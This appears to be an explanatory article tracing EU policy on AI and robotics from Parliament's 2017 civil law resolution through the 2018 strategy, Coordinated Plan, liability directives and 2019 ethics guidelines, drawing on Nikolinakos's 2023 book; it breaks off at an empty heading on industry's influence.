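# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on the History of EU Policy for AI and Robotics before the AI Act

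## What is Nikolinakos's account of EU AI policy?

Nikos Th. Nikolinakos, a technology lawyer in Athens, covers the history of EU AI policy in *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies* (2023), a 741-page book. In his account, the policy moved from non-binding requests and plans towards binding law. He begins with a European Parliament resolution on robots from February 2017, then goes through the resolutions, strategies, expert guidelines and consultation paper that EU bodies issued before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The book ends with the draft Act partway through the legislative process. The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

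### The author

Nikolinakos came to AI from telecommunications. He has a law degree from Athens and a master's degree and doctorate from Edinburgh. According to his speaker's biography at the Delphi Economic Forum, he was general counsel of a large telecoms and internet company before founding his firm, Nikolinakos & Partners, and also advised EETT, the Greek telecoms and post regulator, on competition law and regulatory policy. According to the profile his firm supplied to The Legal 500, a directory of law firms, he was a senior draftsman when Greece and Cyprus wrote the EU's telecoms rules into national law. The directory also lists Twitter, Meta and Netflix among the firm's clients, all of which have an interest in how the EU regulates technology.

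His first book, published in 2006, covered EU competition law in telecoms, media and information technology. The 2023 book came next, followed by *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* (2024), a 637-page book on who should compensate people harmed by AI systems. The two AI books are organised similarly. In the later one, Nikolinakos starts with liability policy from 2015 to 2018, works through the Commission's assessments and consultations, and compares the positions of the Parliament and the Council on a new product liability law up to March 2024. He covers liability mainly in this later book. Although it was a central concern of the 2017 robotics resolution, the word appears only once in the 2023 book's table of contents, in the chapter on the 2020 White Paper.

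### The institutions and their documents

Four EU institutions take part in this history. The European Commission is the EU's executive. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis of the AI Act proposal, describes the Commission as having "a monopoly on policy initiative". With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. A proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each can amend the text, and both must approve the same version before it becomes law. The European Council, despite its similar name, is a separate body made up of the heads of state or government. It sets the EU's general political direction but does not pass laws.

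The Commission holds this monopoly because the EU treaties charge it with promoting the general interest of the Union, apart from any one government or party. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, however, a majority of Parliament's members can ask the Commission to submit a proposal. The Commission may decline, but it must give its reasons. Such a request takes the form of a resolution "with recommendations to the Commission". Parliament used this form for the Civil Law Rules on Robotics in February 2017 and again on 20 October 2020 for a resolution on the ethics of AI and robotics, which Kritikos (2023) outlines in lecture slides. The 2020 resolution included the full text of the regulation Parliament wanted, but it was still only a request.

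A resolution is a formal statement on which Parliament votes. A communication sets out the European Commission's policy to the other institutions. The Commission's AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), is a communication addressed to the Parliament, the European Council, the Council and two advisory committees. A white paper is a step closer to legislation, because it lays out the Commission's options for action in some field and usually invites comment on them. None of these documents creates duties for companies or rights for citizens.

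Directives and regulations both have the force of law. A directive requires each member state to achieve a certain result but lets it write the national rules for doing so, a step called transposition. Nikolinakos did this work on telecoms. A regulation applies directly in every member state. In the Greek chapter of *TMT 2025*, a legal guide to technology, media and telecoms, Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025) list the AI Act, a regulation, among the laws that govern AI in Greece. The EU's new product liability rules are a directive, so the chapter gives December 2026 as the date by which they would replace the existing Greek regime for defective products.

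National parliaments still have to decide who will enforce an EU regulation. Greece did so for the AI Act with law 5321/2026. PwC's summary of the law, *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026), reports that the telecoms regulator Nikolinakos once advised is now the country's notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

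Soft law consists of guidelines, plans and declarations that steer conduct without being legally binding. EU institutions can produce it quickly, because it does not have to pass through both the Parliament and the Council, and they can revise it as the technology changes. But nobody can enforce it in court. Soft law can still influence later binding law. For example, EU legislators explain their reasons for the AI Act in numbered paragraphs called recitals. In *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they recall the seven "non-binding" principles that an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019, and mention them alongside the Act's binding rules.

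### The story in four parts

Springer sells the chapters of Nikolinakos's 2023 book, which contain his arguments, but the front matter, table of contents and a description are free to read. They show the book's stated aim, the order of its topics and how much space each one gets.

Nikolinakos divides the book into four parts. Part I is about "launching a European initiative" on AI. After an introductory chapter, it discusses the 2017 resolution, the Commission's reply, a public consultation by Parliament, a European Council meeting in October 2017 and a declaration of cooperation. It then covers the 2018 AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, under which the Commission and the member states aligned their AI investment and policy. It ends with the Council's meeting of 18 February 2019.

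Part II covers the ethical framework, focusing on the work on Trustworthy AI by the Commission's expert group, which defines the term as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Nikolinakos discusses the group's four ethical principles, then its seven practical requirements, and then the list of questions organisations can use to check their own systems.

The turning point comes in Part III, under the title "Shifting from a Soft-Law Approach Towards a Legislative Process". It has two chapters, one on the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 and one on the regulation that Parliament drafted that October. Part IV, on "the emerging EU legal framework", pairs the revised Coordinated Plan of 2021 with the AI Act proposal and the amendments that followed it. (The publisher's description leaves the introductory chapter uncounted and so arrives at seven chapters; the printed book has eight.)

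These parts are stages in an argument more than periods of time, and they overlap. The European Group on Ethics, a panel that advises the Commission, issued its statement on AI in March 2018, a month before the 2018 AI strategy, but Nikolinakos discusses it in Part II with the rest of the ethics. The Commission also continued to use soft law once legislation began. It published the revised Coordinated Plan, which is soft law, in the same month as the AI Act proposal. The word "shifting" in the title of Part III therefore fits the Commission's approach to risk better than its policy as a whole, because it kept using plans for investment and research.

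Other writers describe the same movement. Πώποτας (2023), in *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, calls it a transition from self-regulation based on ethical recommendations to legal rules. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, calls it a "legal turn" and begins its history of EU AI policy with the 2018 strategy. Nikolinakos starts a year earlier, with Parliament taking the first step. Any starting point is partly a choice, since AI had been present in European policy debate "for quite some time" before it caught the public's interest, according to the working paper *AI Policy in Europe*.

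### Thesis and method

The publisher's description attributes one claim directly to Nikolinakos, that it is "imperative" for AI to develop within a legal framework that promotes innovation and investment and also addresses the risks of certain uses. The description adds that, in the EU's ethical framework, trust is a prerequisite for a human-centric approach, in which AI serves people and respects their rights.

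Both ideas are close to the Commission's own. In its 2018 AI strategy, the European Commission asked for AI that "is developed and applied in an appropriate framework which promotes innovation", with due regard for European values, fundamental rights and ethical principles. Nikolinakos states his thesis in nearly the same words, but he calls the framework "legal and regulatory" and mentions risks where the Commission mentioned values and rights. The title of Part I repeats a heading from the strategy, "Launching a European initiative on AI", and the heading of section 3.2 is the title of an April 2019 Commission communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*.

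The account therefore largely follows the Commission's framing. It could still be critical, and several headings in the long chapter on the AI Act proposal end in question marks. One is about "Environmental and Societal Impacts", in a section on limiting the high-risk category to systems that harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Others are about predictive policing, testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and whether people should be able to complain directly to the authorities. The headings present these as open questions and don't include his answers.

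Nikolinakos goes document by document. His section on the 2018 AI strategy follows the strategy's own order, covering industrial capacity, then socio-economic change, then the ethical and legal framework, then cooperation between member states. He arranges his discussion of the AI Act proposal by subject, starting with scope and the definition of AI and moving through prohibited practices and high-risk systems to enforcement and fines. According to the book's description, he compares the Commission's text with the Council's successive "compromise" proposals and with amendments from the Parliament's committees and political groups. He also includes comments from companies, business and consumer associations, national authorities and civil society groups. The publisher says the book gives insight into "the reasons behind the European Institutions' different approaches" and predicts that it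 will be a reference work for years. This is a seller's judgement, and no published reviews seem to be openly available to compare it with.

### Where the weight falls

The printed page numbers give a fair idea of what Nikolinakos thought needed the most explaining.

| Subject | Printed pages | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Law Rules on Robotics (2017) | 23–30 | 7 |
| 2018 AI strategy | 38–65 | 27 |
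| Coordinated Plan (2018) | 65–87 | 22 |
| Ethical framework for Trustworthy AI | 101–206 | 105 |
| White Paper (2020) | 211–280 | 70 |
| Parliament's draft regulation (2020) | 281–306 | 25 |
| Revised Coordinated Plan (2021) | 309–326 | 17 |
| AI Act proposal and amendments | 327–725 | 400 |

More than half the book is a commentary on a single draft law, which the publisher calls its "main part". The history itself, from the 2017 resolution to early 2019, takes fewer than 70 pages. Within the ethics part, the expert group's four principles take up 42 pages, six times as many as the 2017 resolution. Page counts are only a rough guide to emphasis, because a resolution of a few dozen paragraphs needs less commentary than a draft regulation with three institutions' versions to compare. Nikolinakos also returned to the liability side of the early debate in his 2024 book.

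The length of some sections reflects what was controversial in 2022. Police use of real-time biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, takes up 27 pages, as many as the entire 2018 AI strategy. General-purpose AI systems, which people can use for many different tasks, have a section of about four pages.

### Where the account stops

The last completed step the book covers is the Council's general approach of 6 December 2022. A general approach is the position that the national governments agree among themselves, usually before Parliament has settled its own. Nikolinakos spends about 16 pages on how Parliament was preparing its text, and the publisher's description refers to the position that Parliament "is likely to adopt". Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, before the book went on sale on 6 July.

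"The AI Act" in the book's title therefore means the proposal and its rival versions. The final bargaining between Parliament and Council came afterwards. *Defining the Future*, a later paper on the Act's history, follows the Act through the closing negotiations and provisional agreement of December 2023 to Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024. The adopted law sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. By 2025, Nikolinakos and colleagues were including these models in their Greek guide's list of what the Act's transparency rules cover.

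## What did the Parliament ask for in 2017, and what came of it?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on who pays when a robot causes harm. It also wanted a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, and a code of ethics for robotics engineers. The Commission declined to set up the agency and spent five years studying liability before proposing two directives in 2022. Parliament and the Council adopted one in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the other in 2025.

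Nikolinakos probably starts his history with this resolution because Parliament acted early. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, told members during the debate that theirs would be one of the first parliaments with a comprehensive position on robotics and AI. The resolution also covers both liability and ethics, which Nikolinakos later discusses at length. Its official title mentions only civil law rules, but he adds "Ethical Aspects" in his section heading.

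### From working group to vote

Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, and the group delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. The National Law Review traces much of the draft's content to Robolaw, an EU-funded research project on driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament. The committee approved her text by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*.

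The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February 2017 and voted the next day. The transcript is on the European Parliament's Polish-headed page *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). In her speech, Delvaux asked unsuccessfully for a debate on a universal basic income, in case robots destroyed more jobs than they created. In the European Parliament's Bulgarian-language press release *Роботика* (2017), she welcomed the adoption of her report but said the liberal, centre-right and conservative groups had ignored people's worries about work.

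The same press release gives the result as 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. A European Parliament procedural summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The two counts conflict, but both show a comfortable majority.

### The requests

In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members asked for a directive covering developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. They thought it appropriate "to start with civil liability issues", given the stage that robotics had reached. Before anyone could write such a law, they needed to settle what it applied to. Members asked the Commission to propose common definitions, taking into account five characteristics of a "smart robot":

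- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion)
- it has at least a minor physical support
- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment
- it is not alive in the biological sense

The physical support matters most because a program without a body would fall outside the definition. The list in the resolution's annex is slightly different. It leaves out the criterion that a robot not be alive and does not mark learning as optional, so the Commission received two versions of the definition it was supposed to refine.

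The Parliament wanted an EU-wide register for the categories of advanced robot that needed one. An EU Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence might run it. The agency would also give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory advice, and have its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts.

The European Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate two approaches to liability and did not choose between them itself. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under what members called the risk management approach, the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects is liable, whether or not that person was careless. Parliament was firmer about insurance in the annex to its resolution, which states that a compulsory scheme "should be established", with a compensation fund for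 uninsured cases. The body of the resolution describes compulsory insurance only as a "possible solution" for the Commission to explore.

The ethical part was voluntary. The annexed code sets out four principles for engineers: beneficence (acting in people's best interests), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy (people's informed and uncoerced choice about dealing with robots) and justice (a fair distribution of the benefits). Its practical advice includes building robots so that users can undo unwanted actions. An accompanying "licence" for designers calls for kill switches and for an ethics committee's approval before tests involving people. A licence for users forbids turning a robot into a weapon.

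### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a self-learning delivery robot on city pavements. Over several months the robot learns to save time by cutting close around corners, and it knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She has no contract with the company or the manufacturer.

In 2017 she could have claimed against the manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which made producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. According to the European Parliament, she would have had to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. She could also have claimed against the company under national law, usually by showing that it could have foreseen and avoided the accident. Some rules might have made the company liable even if it was not at fault.

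The pedestrian can easily prove the injury, but proving a defect is much harder because the robot worked as designed when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behavior on the street. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, adds that the 1985 directive did not clearly treat software as a product and let producers escape liability for hazards that were unknown at the time. Even with a good case, the pedestrian would need the robot's records and an expert to interpret them, which is expensive for a claim over a broken wrist. Bertolini reports that the directive seemed to work mainly for high-value claims, such as those over medicines.

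The resolution would have changed this if the Commission had turned it into law. Under strict liability, the pedestrian would no longer have to find a defect. Under risk management, she would claim against whoever could best control the danger, perhaps the company operating the robot. Either way, an insurer would normally pay, or the fund would if there was no insurance. She could use the robot's registration number to find the fund and its contributors. Investigators could access the source code and input data, and advanced robots would carry a "black box" recording the logic behind their decisions.

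Members also wanted each party's final share of liability to reflect how much it had instructed or trained the robot. They warned against confusing skills that someone had taught the robot with skills it had learned by itself. It would have been hard to prove whether the robot had been taught to cut corners or had learned to by itself, but that dispute would mostly have been between the company, the manufacturer and their insurers, and the pedestrian could have been paid before it was settled.

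Bertolini disputes Parliament's claim that traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions. He argues that if somebody invented a time machine overnight and it injured a passenger the next day, a judge could still apply the general rules on fault that exist in every member state. Victims therefore have some protection without a special law, but the outcome is harder to predict, and courts in different countries may decide the same accident differently.

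### Electronic personality

The best-known passage of the resolution is the last of six options that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". This option was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. The most advanced autonomous ones, at least, could then become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also included "possibly applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions" or deal with third parties independently.

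Parliament asked for the idea to be studied. Its press office made the request sound stronger, reporting that members had called on the Commission to create the status in the long term. Elsewhere in the resolution, members noted that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The case for electronic personality rests on a comparison with companies. Lawmakers treat a company as a legal person for practical reasons, such as keeping its assets apart from those of its owners, though nobody thinks it is a human being. Similarly, a robot with a legal identity and its own fund would give an accident victim a single defendant with money to pay. Bertolini reads the proposal as a technical device, not a claim about what robots are.

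Several members read the idea of electronic personality differently, or disliked its practical effects. Dita Charanzová, who had written the internal market committee's opinion on the report, told the European Parliament that "robots are not humans, it is pure science fiction to think otherwise". Kaja Kallas, for the industry committee, objected that both electronic personality and strict liability would shift responsibility away from the people who use robots. In 2018, experts in AI and robotics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personality. Bertolini finds this criticism misplaced, because it treats a legal convenience as a claim about the nature of machines. He points out that even the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had argued in 2004 that artificial agents could count as moral agents, co-wrote an article in 2018 against legal personhood for robots.

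Bertolini nevertheless opposes electronic personality for existing and reasonably foreseeable technology, because he thinks strict liability and insurance would work better. A robot has only the money that people set aside for it, so someone must fund the insurance or compensation pot in any case, and the victim can then be paid without the robot becoming a legal person. Parliament later rejected the idea too, in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability, and put liability on the people and companies that operate AI systems.

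### The Commission's reply and the public consultation

Moedas had largely given the Commission's answer before the vote. He told the European Parliament that laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was evaluating the 1985 directive. He said members' proposals would need wider consultation and analysis "before we can draw conclusions, including on the possible legislative needs".

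The formal follow-up came on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review carried a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling, which gives these responses:

| Parliament's request | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Common definitions of smart robots | Study the criteria and decide whether regulators need definitions |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | Declined; a high-level advisory body instead |
| Law on civil liability | Continue evaluating the 1985 directive; assess liability based on risk |
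| Safety and testing | Evaluate the machinery rules; set up cross-border corridors for testing automated cars |
| Support for research | More money for SPARC, a public-private robotics programme |

The Commission accepted most readily the requests that matched work it had already begun. SPARC, for example, already had €700 million of EU money.

Parliament also held a public consultation, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced on 7 February, nine days before the vote. Its purpose was to gather views on the committee's report and material for a study of the costs of not acting at EU level. The consultation closed on 1 June, two weeks after the Commission had replied. In *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the preliminary results, Evas (2017) reported 298 complete responses, 259 from individuals and 39 from organisations. The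 consultation used a 15-question survey for the general public and a longer one for specialists.

About 90% of respondents thought robotics and AI needed regulation. Of those, 96% wanted the rules made at EU or international level and 4% preferred to leave them to member states. Most respondents viewed the technology positively, and privacy was a major concern about AI. Opponents of regulation said it was too early, or that rules would hold back innovation.

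These figures are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought, because people chose to take part, and of the individuals who did, 72% were men and 65% had at least a master's degree. McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*, a law firm's note on the findings released that October, reports strong support for a central EU regulatory body. But Evas's slides show a preference for common rules, which is different from wanting an agency.

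### What happened to the liability requests

The Commission passed the liability question to two expert groups, one on the 1985 directive and one on new technologies. Bertolini writes that in 2019 the experts recommended extending the definition of a product to software and making operators liable without fault. On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted its own draft regulation on liability and a separate resolution on the ethics of AI. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur for the draft regulation.

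Parliament's draft was far more definite than the 2017 resolution. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Their only defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond their control. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could show they had taken all reasonable precautions. The scheme Bertolini describes did not include a compulsory fund or an electronic person.

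On 28 September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's fault rules and made them easier for victims to use. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. Bertolini considers this a sharp break with the experts' advice, because victims would still have had to base their claims on fault.

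Parliament and the Council adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It covers software, including AI, and has rules on access to evidence and presumptions of defect and causation. The pedestrian in the example would find it easier to claim against the manufacturer than in 2017. But her claim would still depend on a defect, and the directive keeps the defence for unknown hazards. It also gives her no strict-liability claim against the company operating the robot.

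In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, citing the lack of agreement on a final text. In Parliament, Voss wanted to continue, while the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Many members criticised the Commission's decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. The Commission still withdrew the directive, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

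Nikolinakos had finished his book on liability by then. According to the publisher's description, *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* reaches much the same diagnosis as the pedestrian's case suggests. National fault rules suit AI badly because autonomy and opacity make fault and causation hard to prove, and the 1985 directive left out some products, businesses and kinds of damage. In the bookseller Kriso's chapter list, the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive come last before the conclusions. The book came out in October 2024, when both directives still seemed likely to be part of the solution.

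### A "great reversal"?

Bertolini published his study in July 2025, while the withdrawal was still under discussion. He calls the whole history "a great reversal". In his account, EU institutions first planned binding rules on liability and voluntary principles for everything else. After Ursula von der Leyen became Commission president in December 2019, they reversed this approach. The AI Act made the preventive rules binding, and work on liability rules lagged.

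The label fits Parliament's 2017 programme well, because members put liability first, asked for a directive on it and left the engineers' code voluntary. It fits the Commission less well, although Bertolini attributes the change primarily to the Commission. In 2017 the Commission promised to evaluate and consult, and in 2018 it appointed experts. It had not committed itself to the strict liability that Parliament and the experts later favoured, so it had less to reverse. The original division was also less clean than the label suggests. The register that Parliament wanted in 2017 would have been a binding preventive measure, and the 2024 directive is a binding liability law.

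Bertolini also has a stake in this history, part of which concerns a proposal he supported and the Commission passed over. In an earlier study, also called *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2020) recommended to the same committee that the party best able to manage a technology's risks should be strictly liable, as the single target for claims. His 2025 study again proposes strict liability for a single operator, this time for high-risk AI.

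Still, his account shows that Parliament wanted binding rules from the beginning. Nikolinakos's 2023 book, read alone, can give the impression that they were a later idea, because its parts run from soft law towards legislation. The rules Parliament wanted were about compensation after an accident, while the law the Commission proposed in 2021 was mainly about preventing accidents.

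## What did the 2018 AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan set in motion?

The 2018 AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan led to more EU money for AI research, national AI strategies in 23 member states, and voluntary ethics guidelines. Neither contained a new law on AI. The Commission relied on existing rules, promised to look for gaps in them, and left national governments to decide how closely to follow the plan. More than five years later, EU auditors found that the Commission's coordination with those governments had achieved little.

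### The governments' mandate

In September 2017 the EU's heads of state and government met in Tallinn for a summit on digital policy. The consultancy McKinsey had prepared a report for them that put Europe behind the United States and China. McKinsey estimated external investment in AI in 2016 at $3–4 billion in Europe, $8–12 billion in Asia and $15–23 billion in North America. Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, calls the report influential, and the Commission cited it in the 2018 AI strategy, the Coordinated Plan and the White Paper.

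On 19 October 2017, the European Council said the EU urgently needed to respond to trends such as AI while keeping strong safeguards for personal data, digital rights and ethics. It asked the Commission to propose a European approach. Parliament had asked for a directive that February, but the European Council left the choice of instruments to the Commission.

On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania joined later. In *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, Stix (2019) reports that the signatories agreed to stay in close dialogue with the Commission, to modernise national policies where needed, and to keep humans "at the centre of AI development". The declaration was not binding, but Stix considers it a serious statement of intent.

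### The strategy's three aims

The Commission published the strategy two weeks later. It wanted to increase investment in AI and its use across the economy, prepare people for changes in work and society, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework.

The European Commission estimated that public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017. It wanted at least €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, and then more than €20 billion a year for a decade. The 2017 figure was rough because officials assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share on AI to the Commission, which had devoted about 13% of its own information technology research budget to it.

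The Commission could promise only its own money. It raised AI spending under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, by around 70%, to about €1.5 billion for 2018–2020. It expected public-private partnerships to add €2.5 billion. Together these sums made up a fifth of the three-year target, and the rest depended on governments and other companies making similar efforts.

Some of the money was meant to help ordinary businesses use AI. In 2017 only 10% of small and medium-sized companies analysed large data sets, compared with 25% of large ones. The Commission planned to build on more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that advise companies on technology. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts asks the nearest hub for help. Experts visit the factory, study the production process, then propose and install an AI system, and the EU pays part of the cost.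 An online "AI-on-demand platform" would give companies access to data, computing power and algorithms.

The Commission said AI's effect on jobs was hard to quantify but might fall most heavily on lower-skilled work. It promised retraining schemes for occupations at risk and internships in digital skills. It also intended to widen a fund for workers who lose their jobs when production moves abroad, so that the fund would cover job losses from automation too. Member states are mainly responsible for education and employment policy, so the Commission could do little more than fund and advise.

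### Existing law and promised reviews

The European Commission considered the EU's existing rules "strong and balanced". The most important for AI was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by machine. It also gives them the right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. For physical products, the Commission relied on safety laws for machinery, radio equipment and consumer goods, and on the 1985 Product Liability Directive. It also urged Parliament and the Council to adopt its pending proposals on cybersecurity, online privacy and the free flow of non-personal data.

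It made these commitments about future rules:

- draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018
- guidance by mid-2019 on how to interpret the Product Liability Directive in the light of new technology
- a report by mid-2019 on gaps in the safety and liability rules for AI, robotics and connected devices
- a review of existing legal frameworks "if necessary"

The Commission left open the possibility of legislation. It wrote that self-regulation could provide a first set of benchmarks, but that public authorities had to make sure the legal framework respected EU values and fundamental rights. In 2018 this meant checking existing laws and perhaps amending them. The Commission did not promise a separate law for AI.

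### How the Coordinated Plan worked

Officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission drew up the plan between June and November 2018, and the Commission published it in two parts on 7 December. The shorter part, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is a communication that sets out the main objectives. Its annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contains the actions. Ulnicane, citing the White Paper, puts the number of actions at about 70. Most were for 2019 and 2020, and the participants agreed to review the plan every year.

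Most of the actions paired EU funding with a request to national governments:

| Area | What the Commission planned | What it asked of member states |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies | Agree common indicators and monitor progress | Adopt a strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels |
| Research centres | €50 million for networks in 2020 | Map their centres in 2019 |
| Testing sites | About €1.5 billion after 2020 | Match it, for €3 billion in total |
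| Innovation hubs | Over €100 million in 2019–2020, then up to €900 million | Identify hubs with AI expertise; match the later money |
| Data | Up to €1 billion after 2020 for a common data space | Find public data sets that others could reuse |
| Advanced digital skills | €700 million after 2020 | Include skills in national strategies; share ways to keep talent |

The sums for the years after 2020 were proposals that still needed approval in the EU budget. In its work on data, the Commission prioritised two health projects. One would link collections of genetic data, after 19 governments had committed to making at least a million sequenced genomes accessible by 2022. The other would create a shared database of anonymised medical images donated by patients, starting with common cancers. The testing sites would let companies try out AI in real conditions, for example in hospitals or on cross-border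 roads. Some might include regulatory sandboxes, where authorities relax certain rules during a trial.

Member states took on no legal duties under the plan. The European Commission wrote that all of them "need to put in place" national strategies, but under the plan's action they "are encouraged" to do so, and each could decide its strategy's form and content. France, Finland, Sweden, the UK and Germany already had one. Stix suggests that this may have been the first time a group of countries tried a light form of coordination on AI governance.

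Ministers endorsed the plan on 18 February 2019. In the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019), they again encouraged governments to meet the mid-2019 deadline and said the Council should play a key role in monitoring the plan. They also wanted the EU to review existing laws where appropriate, including on safety, privacy, liability and "decisions and actions taken without human interaction", but went no further towards asking for regulation. According to Agence Europe's *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2019), some governments, including Ireland's, already looked likely to miss the deadline.

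### Did the plan meet its targets?

The EU met its target of more than €20 billion in AI investment for 2018–2020, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*. But the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported in May 2024 that the EU had fallen further behind the United States over those years, with the investment gap more than doubling to over €10 billion.

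The auditors doubted that the plan had much influence on national spending. They found that the Commission's coordination with member states had "limited effects", because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. It had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and nobody had settled how much each country should contribute to the targets. Spending grew, but it is therefore unclear whether the plan caused the growth. The auditors also found that testing facilities, data spaces and the on-demand platform had been slow to start, and that EU funding had not significantly increased private co-financing. The targets had not changed since 2018. The participants had planned annual reviews, but Ulnicane dates the first to 2021.

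In its reply, the European Commission (2024) cited the 23 national strategies as evidence that the plan had worked, although it admitted that some had come late. The other four member states still had none. The Commission also said that the innovation hubs and testing facilities were now fully operational, and that in 2023 it had begun work on a new system for monitoring national strategies and investment.

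The two sides also give different accounts of EU spending after 2020. The EU underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, started late in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The Commission says it mobilised more than €3 billion in 2021–2022, well above its goal of €1 billion a year. The Commission was counting money offered in calls for proposals, which may explain some of the difference.

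The governments largely sided with the auditors. In a Council document described in Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*, they wrote that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for a revised plan. Ministers approved their formal response to the audit on 5 November 2024.

### The ethics guidelines

The Commission assigned the work on ethics to a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, chosen through an open call from industry, universities and civil society. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received comments from more than 500 organisations and individuals. It published the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019.

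Ó Fathaigh (2019) writes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the experts wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. Robustness is social as well as technical, because a well-meant system can still cause harm. The experts based the ethical and robust parts on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and reaches its results. They kept versions of three of the four principles in Parliament's 2017 code for robotics engineers, but replaced beneficence with explicability, which matters more for software whose reasoning is hard to follow.

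They then turned the principles into seven requirements for AI systems:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and the system supports their fundamental rights.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** developers try to prevent risks from the start.
- **Privacy and data governance:** personal data stay protected throughout the system's life.
- **Transparency:** people can find out about the data, the system and the business model behind it.
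- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider the effects on society and the environment.
- **Accountability:** someone is responsible for the system and its results.

The last chapter is an assessment list that developers and organisations using AI can use to check their own systems. A company that buys software to sort job applications, for example, might ask whether it treats women and men equally, who can overrule it, and who is responsible for a wrongful rejection. The company doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside. The Commission planned to test the list with users in the summer of 2019, and the group was to revise it in early 2020.

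### Industry's influence

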